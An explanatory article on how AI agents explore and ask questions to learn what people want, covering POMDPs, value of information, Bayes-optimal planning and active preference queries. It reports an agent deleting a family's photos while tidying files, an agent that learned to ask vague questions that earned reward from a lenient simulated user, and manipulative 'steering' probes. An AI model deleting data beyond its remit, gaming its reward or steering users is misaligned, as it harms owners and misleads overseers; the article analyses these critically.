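# How AI agents explore to find out what humans will reward

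## What the agent does not know, and how it can find out

Reward learning studies how an AI agent can work out what people want from what they say and do. For example, someone might give an AI assistant access to a crowded desktop and type "tidy the files". The assistant can read, move or delete any file, but it doesn't know whether the person wants everything sorted into folders or the old files deleted. If it guesses wrong, the person will either still have old files to clear out or lose something they meant to keep.

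Products already take requests like this. *Organize files across your desktop*, a help page for Anthropic's Cowork agent, gives an example prompt for organising a desktop by content and treats rules about what to keep, archive or delete as optional. In the example, the agent sorts more than 180 items into five main folders. It also removes three junk files and four empty folders, which the prompt never mentioned. Anthropic says the agent will ask before it deletes anything that looks important, but to decide whether to ask, the agent must already guess what matters to the owner.

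Some accidents with files happen because the agent is wrong about what a folder contains, even though the user's wishes are clear. Futurism reported that Nick Davidov, a developer, said he had asked Cowork to "organize" his wife's desktop and it wiped out nearly two decades of family photos. By the agent's own account, its script ran a delete command on a folder it took to be empty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent rate its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in the next action. A score of 0.5 for uncertainty about the request means that the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice the goal leaves open.

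Agents do not reliably handle either kind of ignorance. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is fine to carry out, and the other differs in a single detail that should make the agent refuse or ask. The best of 17 models got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. The altered details range from ambiguous instructions to broken tools, so the score does not separate ignorance about the person from ignorance about the world.

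### The decision problem

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person concerned. For the owner of the desktop, it might give 2 to sorted folders and 0 to a purge, or the reverse. Each of these candidates is a *reward hypothesis*, and the agent's *belief* is the set of probabilities it gives to the competing hypotheses. A *probe* is any question, proposal or action that the agent chooses at least partly for what the person's response will reveal. "Shall I delete the 2019 invoices?" is a probe, and so is moving ten files and waiting to see whether anyone objects. To learn from the response, the agent needs a *user model*, which is an assumption about how a person with given preferences answers, chooses or acts. Without one, the agent can't tell which preferences a "no" is evidence for.

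The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that collects as much reward as possible over time. In an MDP the agent always knows which state it is in. In the partially observable version (POMDP), it only receives observations that depend on the hidden state, so it keeps a probability for each state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. A POMDP can describe an agent that is unsure what a person wants if the person's reward function is treated as part of the hidden state.

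A textbook example, which Sutton and Barto use in their teaching slides, has two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward. The agent may listen before opening a door, for a small penalty, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door at first, one growl on the left raises the probability that it is there to 0.85, and a second growl on the left raises it to about 0.97. Whether to listen again depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain in reward from deciding after learning something instead of before. The file problem has the same form, with the owner's wish in place of the tiger's position and asking a question in place of listening.

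In general, every action in a POMDP both changes the world and gathers information, so Kaelbling and colleagues do not separate actions into these two kinds. Stopping to ask the way gives a robot information but also delays it. If it drives on instead, it may crash and so learn that it was in a dead end. Similarly, when the assistant deletes a folder, it changes the owner's files and may also find out whether the owner wanted that folder.

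The agent therefore faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. It exploits when it takes the action that looks best given what it knows, and explores when it gives up some immediate reward to learn. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, needs exploration. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state, is guaranteed to converge only if it tries each one infinitely often, and an agent that always takes the best-looking action doesn't do this. The usual remedy is to act at random a small fraction of the time. This does little harm in a simulator, but an assistant that did it on someone's computer might delete a folder they need.

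*Probabilistic Exploration in Planning while Learning* (2013), which also calls exploration "probing", argues that an agent should explore where its uncertainty affects how good its plans look. For example, an assistant about to sort files doesn't need to find out the owner's favourite colour, because the answer wouldn't change how it rates its plans for sorting them.

### Working backwards from behaviour

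Solving an MDP means going from a reward function to behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem and its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) handles this uncertainty by computing a probability for each reward function instead of choosing one, which gives the agent a belief in the sense above.

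More observation does not always narrow an agent's belief about what a person values. Rawat and Rust describe whole families of reward functions that produce identical behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. For example, an owner who has never deleted a file may treasure the old ones or may never have run short of disk space, and an agent cannot tell which by watching them use a half-empty disk. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, from a person's behaviour in two environments whose workings differ enough. The best theoretical reason for an agent to probe is that it can learn some of what it needs to know only when somebody changes the situation or asks.

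### A model of noisy choice

People do not always pick what they like best, so a user model has to leave room for noise. The standard one makes the probability of choosing A over B depend on the difference in reward:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,(R_A-R_B))}$$

Here R_A and R_B are the person's rewards for the two options, and β sets how closely choices follow rewards. If the rewards are equal, the person chooses each option with probability one half.

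Suppose the assistant shows the owner two plans: A sorts the files and B deletes the old ones. It holds two hypotheses at even odds. Under "sort", A is better by 2; under "delete", B is better by 2. Let β be 1. The owner picks A. If "sort" is true, the probability of that choice was 1/(1+e⁻²), about 0.88, and if "delete" is true it was about 0.12. Bayes' rule then gives "sort" a probability of

$$\frac{0.5\times0.88}{0.5\times0.88+0.5\times0.12}\approx0.88$$

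So one choice of A moves the belief from 0.50 to about 0.88. A second choice of A, if it is independent, raises it to 0.98, while a choice of B would return it to 0.50. If an owner answers the same question twice in a minute, the answers are probably not independent and should count as one piece of evidence.

With β at 0, people choose at random and the agent learns nothing. With β at 0.5, the same choice raises the probability of "sort" only to 0.73, while with β at 5 it raises it to nearly 1. If an agent assumes β is 5 when it is actually 0.5, it will be misled about 27% of the time, when people pick the option they like less. Each of those choices will make it more than 99.9% sure of the wrong hypothesis.

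The meaning of β is less settled than its place in the formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat it as a measure of rationality. They derive the formula for a person who settles for a good-enough option, which on average is worse than the best by a fixed amount. The larger that amount, the lower the β. Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose the option they like best, and their choices look random only because the observer does not see everything that affects their preferences.

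Reading β as a measure of error and reading it as a measure of hidden preference give the same probabilities but suggest different behavior for the agent. Suppose the owner keeps a folder that the agent was confident they would delete. This may be a slip if β measures error, but if it measures hidden preference, the owner had a reason to keep the folder and the agent would do harm by deleting it. Choice frequencies alone cannot show which reading is right, and hidden preference seems the safer default for an assistant that can delete files.

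Developers of language models also use this formula, with β set to 1, when they train from human feedback (RLHF). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a number, to people's choices between pairs of responses. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high numbers. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the fitting step looks for the single scoring that makes the recorded choices most probable. A Bayesian learner would instead keep a belief over many scorings. The developers may use a fixed set of comparisons or gather new ones as they go, and choosing which to gather is a kind of probing. The resulting score is a proxy, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it reflects whatever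 criteria the annotators used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that pooling many raters doesn't produce a neutral "human preference", because the score depends on how the developers sampled and combined the judgements. A language model trained this way can have a fair idea of what raters tend to like and still not know whether this owner wants this folder deleted.

### Corrections, silence and the off switch

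People reveal preferences in ways other than choosing between two plans on a screen. Jeon and colleagues showed that the same formula covers many of these, and called the idea *reward-rational choice*. The agent needs to know which options the person was choosing from, even if nobody listed them, and how to translate each one into something the agent could do. It then treats the person's act as a noisy choice of the option with the highest reward. For the desktop, the translation is roughly as follows.

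| What the owner does | What they could have done instead | What the agent compares |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "sort" to "sort or delete?" | Answered "delete" | The two plans |
| Files a few documents by hand | Filed them in any other way | That way of filing and all the others |
| Drags one file back out of the bin | Made some other change, or none | The plan adjusted to fit that change and the plan adjusted to fit others |
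| Switches the agent off | Let it carry on | Stopping now and finishing the plan |
| Types "keep the invoices" | Typed another instruction | The plans that fit each instruction |
| Gives a thumbs-down | Given a thumbs-up | What the agent did and what the owner expected |

The agent can also learn from whether the owner switches it off, and the arithmetic is the same as before. Suppose the agent has begun deleting, and finishing is better than stopping by 2 under "delete" and worse by 2 under "sort". If the owner halts it, the probability of "sort" rises from 0.50 to 0.88, and if the owner lets it run, the probability of "delete" rises to 0.88 instead.

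That last step holds only if the owner was watching. On its page, Anthropic invites users to grant access and walk away, and an owner in another room has not chosen to let the deletion continue. An agent that counts their silence as consent is wrong about which options the owner had, a risk that Jeon and colleagues call a major concern for reward learning.

When a person can give several kinds of feedback, which kind they choose is also evidence of what they will reward. Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with a goal and some lava, where a simulated person could correct a robot's path or switch it off. If every possible correction led through lava, switching the robot off was the better choice, and a learner that considered the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad. It lost less reward in new environments than a learner that ignored the alternatives,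 and this advantage grew as the simulated person became better at picking the right kind of feedback. The test favored this learner because the simulated person chose feedback by the same sort of formula that the learner assumed. Real people may also act partly to teach. *Assistance games* model this possibility by having the human and the agent share a reward function that only the human knows.

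### Wanting, saying and rewarding

A probe can uncover what the person wants, what they will say, or what they will reward. These often agree, but they can differ. For example, the desktop's owner may want to keep the tax records, say "just get rid of all of it", and give a thumbs-up that evening on seeing a clean screen, months before the tax office asks for the records.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) gives a small example of a user's words differing from what the user wants. A user tells an agent to delete a TODO file. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user replies, "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent deletes the file and saves a note to its memory that this user prefers decisive action without confirmation. The remark was decent evidence of what the user wanted for one scratch file, but the agent recorded it as a general preference. That preference would also apply to another of the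 paper's tasks, cancelling an apparently duplicate appointment whose slot is released immediately.

An agent can learn to ask questions that earn reward without learning to work out which detail is missing. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), researchers trained an agent to ask clarifying questions of a simulated user with a hidden goal. The simulated user was cooperative and answered any vague question, such as whether there was anything to add, by revealing the next piece of the goal. The agent soon asked little else, because vague questions earned reward with this particular user. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training.

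How an agent probes matters as much as what it wants to learn. Asking means questioning the person openly and leaving the answer to them. Testing means acting on the person, or on something they care about, to see how they react, whether or not they know about the test. Steering, where manipulation begins, means choosing a probe to get a particular answer, so that the response reflects the agent's influence more than the person's wishes. An assistant that sends "You don't really need all this old clutter, do you?" because it expects a yes is steering, even though it appears to be asking.

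## How much an answer is worth: Bayes-optimal exploration

Before asking the owner anything, the assistant has to decide whether the answer is worth the interruption. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the owner wants the files sorted and a 0.4 probability that the owner wants the old ones deleted. It gets a reward of 10 if it does what the owner wants and 0 if it does the other. If the assistant acts now, its best choice is to sort, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. If it knew what the owner wanted, it would get 10 every time. A perfectly reliable answer is therefore worth 10 − 6 = 4.

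Real answers are less reliable than that. Suppose the owner's answer is right 80% of the time. The owner will say "sort" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the probability that "sort" is true then rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, which makes A worth 8.57. With probability 0.44 the owner will say "delete". That answer raises "delete" to about 0.73, so the assistant switches to B, now worth 7.27. On average it gets

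$$0.56\times 8.57+0.44\times 7.27\approx 8.0$$

The noisy answer is worth 8.0 − 6 = 2.0, so the assistant should ask only if asking reduces the reward by less than that. All the value comes from the chance of switching to B, because after "sort" the assistant does what it would have done anyway. If the owner's answers were right only 60% of the time, "delete" would bring the assistant's belief to even odds, so it would have no reason to switch and one answer would be worth nothing.

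In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) credit this way of valuing information to Howard (1966) and to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). The burden of asking has to be measured on the same scale as the reward. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) counts the mental effort and time it takes to answer as part of this burden.

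### Bits and reward

*Information gain* measures an answer by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty. At odds of 0.6 to 0.4, the assistant's uncertainty is 0.97 bits. After the 80% answer it averages 0.70 bits, so the answer yields about 0.27 bits. If the assistant thought the owner was equally likely to be left-handed or right-handed, and could get a fully reliable answer by asking, that answer would yield a full bit. It would still be worth nothing, because neither plan depends on it. An agent that chose questions by information gain would therefore ask about handedness first.

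Counting only bits about the reward function rules out the question about handedness, but the assistant can still ask questions whose answers won't change its plan. For example, it may be unsure whether the owner likes long or short folder names, but the answer is of no use if both plans leave the names alone. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raise this objection against assistants that keep asking until their uncertainty falls below a threshold. Information gain is easier to compute, though, because it requires only the belief after each possible answer. The value of information also requires the best plan for each of those beliefs, and finding a plan can take a lot of computation.

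### Why free information doesn't hurt, and when it does

Write p for the probability of "sort". Plan A is worth 10p and plan B is worth 10(1 − p), so the better of the two is worth

$$\max\{10p,\;10(1-p)\}$$

Plotted against p, the best plan's expected reward is a V with its lowest point, 5, at p = 0.5. The 80% answer moves p from 0.6 to either 0.86 or 0.27, and the average of those two, weighted by how likely each answer is, is still 0.6. The V is convex, meaning that the weighted average height of any two points on it is never below its height at their average p. The expected reward after the answer therefore can't be lower than before it. The same is true for any number of hypotheses and plans, because each plan's expected reward is a straight-line function of the belief, and the maximum of straight lines is always convex.

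An agent that can ignore an answer can always do what it would have done without one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of this for their assistant, as long as it compares enough candidate actions before acting.

The guarantee holds only when asking carries no penalty. If the question annoys the owner enough to reduce the reward by 3, an answer worth 2.0 leaves the assistant 1 worse off than if it had sorted the files without asking.

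A wrong user model can make an answer harmful even when asking carries no penalty. Suppose the assistant believes the owner is right 80% of the time, but the owner clicks at random. The assistant will follow the answer and get an average reward of 5, when it would have got 6 without asking. It will still calculate an expected reward of 8.0, so it can't detect the mistake from that calculation.

The proof also assumes that the probe does not change the options or the person. Moving ten files to see whether anyone objects may break a spreadsheet that reads from them, and some probes harm the person directly. A question about old files may give the owner the idea of deleting them. Boutilier's model rules this out by assuming that a query never changes the user's preferences. He also mentions a variation in which the system maximises its own profit and uses the user's preferences to predict what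 they will buy. A user might then conceal those preferences, and a user model that assumes honest answers would be wrong.

### Planning over beliefs

The calculation so far covers one question followed by one decision. An agent that can ask again, or learn from what it does, has to plan further ahead. Engineers studied this problem long before anyone applied it to preferences. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Feldbaum, who coined the term *dual control* in 1960–61 for controllers that account for future observations as well as past ones.

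Klenske and Hennig explain the difficulty with a very small system. A controller wants to bring a quantity x to zero. At each step x becomes ax + bu plus noise, where u is the controller's push. It knows a but not b, which is how strongly a push acts. Its best estimate of b is μ, with variance σ², and U is a price on effort. A controller that minimises its expected cost one step ahead chooses

$$u=-\frac{a\mu x}{U+\sigma^2+\mu^2}$$

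The less sure the controller is about b, the larger σ² is and the more gently it pushes. But it can learn b only by pushing. If σ² is large enough, it hardly pushes, learns almost nothing and is about as unsure at the next step. Control theorists call this the *turn-off phenomenon*. An assistant that never asks and leaves the files alone whenever it is unsure has the same problem.

A controller with one step left is right to choose the gentle push, because it will have no chance to use what it learns. With two steps left, Klenske and Hennig found that the best first push was nonzero, in one direction or the other, because it would make the second push more accurate. Control theorists were calling this kind of exploration "probing" by the 1970s.

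Feldbaum's solution was to treat the unknown quantities as part of the system's state. Boutilier did the same for preferences, with a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's reward function. The agent may put a query q to the user at a cost c(q), or make a final decision d. If V(b) is the value of holding belief b and planning well from there, then, leaving out discounting,

$$V(b)=\max\Big\{\max_d \mathbb{E}_b[R(d)],\;\; \max_q\Big(-c(q)+\sum_r P(r\mid q,b)\,V(b_{q,r})\Big)\Big\}$$

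The first part is the expected reward of the best decision available now. The second is the value of the best query, which is its cost plus the average value of the beliefs b_{q,r} that could follow, weighted by the probability of each response r. This is a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a position in terms of the values of the positions that can follow it.

Suppose the assistant can ask the owner at most twice, each question reduces the reward by 0.5, and each answer is independently right 80% of the time. The assistant works backwards, starting with whether to ask the second question. If the first answer is "sort", a second answer of "delete" would only return the probability that the owner wants sorting to 0.6, and the assistant would sort anyway. It therefore stops asking, with an expected reward of 8.57. If the first answer is "delete", a second answer could still change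 the plan and raises the expected reward from 7.27 to 8.0. That leaves 7.5 after subtracting 0.5 for the question, so the assistant asks again. At the start, the expected reward from asking is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.5 − 0.5 = 7.6, compared with 6 for acting at once and 7.5 for asking exactly once.

The assistant explores because what it learns may lead to better decisions, and it stops when the expected improvement is no longer worth the fee. The equation includes no separate reward for exploring. A policy that solves it is called *Bayes-optimal* because it maximises expected reward under the agent's belief, taking into account what the agent will learn from each action. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point about Bayesian agents in general, which never have to choose between exploring and exploiting because the best action may do some of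 both.

Many other methods add a bonus to the reward when the agent tries something uncertain. *Simultaneous active parameter estimation and control using sampling-based Bayesian reinforcement learning* (2017) points out that the designer then chooses how much the agent explores. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) notes that early behaviour is very sensitive to the exact size of the bonus. If the bonus were too large, an assistant would pester people with questions whose answers it doesn't need.

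When ordinary actions also bring reward and teach the agent something, the equation becomes

$$V(s,b)=\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,V(s',b')\big]$$

where s is the state of the world, r is the reward for the next step, γ discounts later rewards, and s′ and b′ are the state and belief that follow. Researchers call this a *Bayes-adaptive* MDP. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, calls its combined states "hyperstates".

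How well Bayes-optimal behaviour works depends on the belief it starts from. If the owner wants the old files moved to a backup drive, but the assistant has considered only "sort" and "delete", it will never reach the right answer, even if it plans its questions perfectly.

### Why exact planning is out of reach

Duff notes that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, call the optimal learning problem intractable. Preferences add another difficulty because utilities can take any value between 0 and 1. Boutilier represents a belief as a mixture of simple distributions, and every yes-or-no answer doubles the number of distributions in the mixture. After 20 answers, one distribution becomes more than a million unless the program prunes them. In a test with only four possible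 outcomes, the main stage of computing his approximate solution took about 3.3 hours on a 2002 computer, although choosing a question afterwards took a fraction of a second.

The simplest shortcut is to look one step ahead. The method in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) always asks the question with the highest value of information and stops when the expected loss from making a recommendation now falls below a set threshold. It ignores what later questions could add. In the file example, suppose answers are right 60% of the time and each question subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward. A single answer is worth nothing, so an agent that looks one step ahead sorts the files without asking and gets 6. An agent that planned for two questions would ask once, ask again only if the owner said "delete", and get about 6.18 after the deductions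 for asking.

Boutilier built a case in which the loss is larger. Six outcomes form a ring, and the user strongly likes two neighbouring ones and cares little for the other four, but the system doesn't know which two. Each of six risky decisions leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes, at even odds. A seventh decision guarantees a safe outcome worth about 0.75. If the system learns that the user likes one particular outcome, two pairs remain possible, and the best risky decision is worth about 0.73, less than the safe one. No single answer changes the decision, so a system using one-step lookahead asks nothing and recommends the safe option. But two or three accurate answers, at 0.02 each, would identify the pair and lead to a decision worth about 0.95.

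Boutilier's planner accounted for the value of asking a sequence of questions, but its approximations sometimes made it get stuck in loops, ask nonsensical questions, or keep asking about something after it had enough information to decide. These mistakes may be worse for the person answering than being asked too few questions.

Without looking ahead, an agent using *Thompson sampling* draws one hypothesis at random according to its belief, does what would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the result. This works well when acting reveals the reward, because an agent that tries the wrong plan finds out, but it works badly for deciding whether to ask. Once the assistant has drawn "sort" and assumes it is true, asking can only lower its expected reward, so it never asks. In the file example, it would sort with probability 0.6 and delete with probability 0.4, for an expected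 reward of 5.2, which is less than the 6 it would get from acting on its best guess.

Guez and colleagues stay closer to the full Bellman equation. Their algorithm, BAMCP, draws a possible world from the belief, simulates a future in it and records the reward. It repeats this many times, running more simulations of the courses of action that look promising. This *Monte Carlo tree search* also samples worlds, but the simulated agent isn't told which one it is in. Its choices can depend only on what it has observed so far, so the search can account for the usefulness of an observation. Guez and colleagues prove that the method approaches the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows without limit, but with a realistic number the search can still miss the value of asking. On one grid-world benchmark, BAMCP scored 32.7, against 21.8 for the best rival method they tested.

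### When seeing the reward costs something

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent sees its reward after every action, but when the reward is a person's judgement, somebody has to spend time giving it. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial in which two treatments are cheap but each doctor's evaluation costs £5,000. After 200 patients the difference between the treatments is tiny, and at some point another evaluation isn't worth the money.

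*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a 2016 workshop, formalizes this problem. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to observe the reward, which subtracts c from its total. The reward counts towards the total whether or not the agent observes it, so an assistant that never observes the reward can annoy its user every day without finding out.

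Krueger and colleagues began with *multi-armed bandits*, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms", like slot machines with unknown average payouts. They measured *regret*, the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm, plus any fees paid. If the agent knows how many rounds there will be, the best strategy is to pay the fee each round up to some point and then never again. After a round in which it doesn't pay, the agent has the same information as before and less time to use anything new it learns, so paying still isn't worthwhile.

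Fees also slow learning. In an ordinary bandit, testing two nearly equal arms loses very little reward. With a fee, every test loses at least c, however close the arms are. Over n rounds, the worst-case regret grows like n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). Ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds.

Exact planning is infeasible even here. For K arms with rewards of 0 or 1, Krueger and colleagues put the number of belief states after n rounds on the order of n^(2K). One of their tests had six arms and 10,000 rounds, which gives about 10^48. Standard shortcuts fail too. Thompson sampling never chooses to observe a reward, for the reason above. Neither does *optimism*, which assumes each uncertain action is as good as it might be, because it also plans as though it knew the rewards. Ordinary Q-learning has a similar problem. Choosing to observe always gives the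 same reward minus the fee, so the agent learns to stop observing even when it still needs the information.

Under the rule they propose instead, the agent estimates the cost of making enough observations to change its mind about which arm is best, and the regret it can expect if it commits now. It pays for an observation if that cost is less than a set fraction of the regret. The rule accounts for more than the next observation because a single observation seldom changes which arm looks best. In their tests, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently when the fee varied between 2 and 50.

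When actions also change the state of the world, it matters which rewards the agent asks to see. If every plan passes through the same state, knowing the reward there doesn't help the agent choose between them. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting position in chess, which no player can avoid. If both of the file assistant's plans begin with reading the list of file names, and the owner has already allowed that, the assistant has no reason to ask whether the owner minds. The agent can also learn how the world works without incurring the penalty for asking, and sometimes it should do this first to find out which rewards are worth asking about.

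Schulze and Evans treated the whole problem as a Bayes-adaptive MDP and applied BAMCP to it. The resulting agent looked at rewards far too rarely. Looking helps only if the agent uses what it learns, and the rough play-outs at the end of each simulation didn't use it, so looking seemed only to lower the total reward. When the agent didn't look, it also gathered no data that would have improved the play-outs. Schulze and Evans changed the algorithm so that the simulated agent learns during each play-out.

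BAMCP++ did nearly as well as possible on a two-armed bandit with more than 15 rounds. With 15 rounds, it still wrongly chose not to look at the reward on the first round, even after 100,000 simulations. On 25 small random problems it averaged 60.2, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that asks for the reward on the first few tries of every action. On a larger problem with 50 episodes, however, the simple rule scored 42.9 and BAMCP++ scored 32.9, because the search had far more possible futures to cover with the same number of simulations.

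### Exploring the world and the person together

So far the person's rating has covered both what happened and how much they liked it. An assistant often has to learn these separately: what a clean-up script will do to the folder, and whether the owner wants that result. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, call this a *bandit alignment problem*. In their simplest version, pulling arm i produces outcome 1 with an unknown probability φ_i and outcome 0 otherwise. The person has an unknown preference θ_i between 0 and 1 for outcome 1 on that arm. The expected reward is

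$$\phi_i\theta_i+(1-\phi_i)(1-\theta_i)$$

which is high when the outcome that usually happens is the one the person prefers. The agent never sees this reward. It learns φ by pulling arms and θ by asking the person, and each question costs 1. Since a pull can never earn more than 1, a question always costs at least as much as the best possible round brings in.

An agent that doesn't ask gains nothing from studying the world, because without information about θ, every arm has an expected reward of one half, even if the agent knows every φ exactly. Thompson sampling never asks, because asking isn't the best action under any hypothesis it might draw. It therefore never learns about θ, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

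Jeon and Van Roy show that two simple schedules also have regret that grows in proportion to time. An agent that asks at fixed intervals keeps giving up reward to get answers it no longer needs. An agent that explores for a fixed period and then only exploits may settle on the wrong arm and never find out. They compare this second schedule to how developers currently train language models on human feedback and then deploy them.

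Krueger and colleagues reach a different conclusion, that an agent should ask for a while and then stop, because their agent knows how many rounds remain and chooses when to stop accordingly. Jeon and Van Roy fix the exploration period in advance and let the number of rounds grow without limit, so even a small chance of error eventually reduces total reward more than any amount of asking would. For an assistant that people will use for years, with no known end date, it makes sense to ask less and less often without ever stopping.

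Roughly, *information-directed sampling* scores each possible choice by taking the reward the agent expects to lose compared with the best action, squaring it, and dividing by the information the agent expects to gain. The agent picks the choice, or the random mix of two, with the lowest ratio. It can therefore ask a question that loses a lot of reward if it expects to learn enough from the answer, or take an action that teaches it little if the expected loss is small. Because the ratio weighs bits against lost reward, it avoids the worst of the handedness problem, but it still gives some weight to learning about arms that will probably never matter.

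Jeon and Van Roy prove that the regret of this method grows no faster than about T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In simulations with 16 arms, regret grew more slowly than this bound, roughly like the square root of T. Agents that explored by trying each pull and each question 100 or 500 times (3,200 or 16,000 rounds) still hadn't found the best arm in a significant number of runs. The simulations cover only ten random instances of a toy problem, and Jeon and Van Roy don't defend the problem's reward formula for other settings. The simulated person also answers as often as the agent asks, with the same penalty each time, while a real owner would probably find the hundredth question more annoying than the first.

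Developers of language models already use bandit methods to choose which comparisons are worth paying people to make. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports that this substantially reduces the cost of feedback without making the models less aligned, but that poorly controlled exploration can make training unstable when a model gathers new feedback during training.

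## Choosing which questions to put to people: active reward learning

So far the file assistant has only had to decide whether to ask one question, "sort or delete?" Most agents could ask far more questions than anyone would answer. A robot arm learning how someone wants their coffee carried could show them any two of the thousands of paths it can follow and ask which is better. A request to choose between two or more options is a *preference query*. Research on *active reward learning* is mostly about how to pick good queries.

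Roboticists usually describe a path by a few measurements, or features, such as how close the mug comes to a laptop and how upright it stays. They assume the reward for a path ξ is a weighted sum of its features, R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ). The robot can measure the features Φ but doesn't know the weights w, so each set of weights is one reward hypothesis.

*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) describes the whole procedure. The robot stores its belief as a sample of possible weights. In many of the experiments, its candidate questions came from a stock of 500,000 random pairs of paths. The robot scores every candidate, asks the one with the highest score, and uses the noisy-choice formula as its user model to update its belief from the answer. Because the scores depend on the belief, it recomputes them before the next question. It stops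 when no question is worth the effort of answering.

The natural way to score a possible question is by its value of information, but *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) calls this intractable for realistic tasks. Researchers therefore use scores that are easier to compute, each of which leads to some bad questions.

### Two options that nobody can tell apart

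*Volume removal*, which Sadigh and colleagues used in 2017, looks for the question whose answer should rule out as much of the belief as possible. Its score works out to

$$1-\sum_q P(q)^2$$

where P(q) is the probability the robot gives to answer q, averaged over its whole belief. With two options the score peaks at 0.5, when the robot considers both answers equally likely. This seems sensible, because there is little point in asking a question if you can predict the answer.

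Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that if questions are scored by how unpredictable their answers are, asking a person to choose between two copies of the same path always gets the top score. The person has no reason to prefer either copy, so each answer has a probability of one half, and the robot learns nothing from it. An answer counts as unpredictable whether the robot doesn't know what the person wants or the person can't tell the options apart.

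A programmer can forbid questions with identical options, but nearly identical options score almost as well. Suppose a household robot knows only that its owner wants it to reach for plates at some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal favours questions that split this range in half, so the robot asks whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The owner can't see the difference and picks at random. If the robot's user model assumes the owner can see the difference, the robot discards half the range based on a random answer.

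According to Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal had worked well in practice because the top-scoring question is hard to find. The optimisation programs returned other questions instead, which could be more informative.

They proposed using information gain about the weights instead, and showed that it is a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

$$I(w;q\mid Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_w\,H(q\mid w,Q)$$

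Here Q is the question and H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the person will answer. The second is how unsure the person would be when answering, averaged over the weights they might have. If the two paths are identical, both terms are 1 bit and the score is 0, the lowest possible. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it easily. The robot still relies on its user model to predict what people find easy. If the model assumes people can judge speeds to a tenth of a metre per second, the robot will go back to asking about 4.9 and 5.1.

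Bıyık and colleagues later tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants taught a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve taught a physical arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour those questions produced. In tests with simulated users, adding an "about equal" option made volume removal much better, but learning was still faster with information gain.

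The 2019 paper also claimed that asking the highest-scoring question each time is provably nearly as good as asking the best possible series of questions. Bıyık and colleagues retracted this claim in 2021. The proof assumes that each extra question is worth less than it would have been earlier, which can fail when the choice of question depends on previous answers. Information gain still has an advantage over looking one step ahead for the value of information. Because it measures progress in bits, an agent using it would ask questions in Boutilier's ring of six outcomes, where an agent using the one-step rule would ask none.

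### Learning only what affects behaviour

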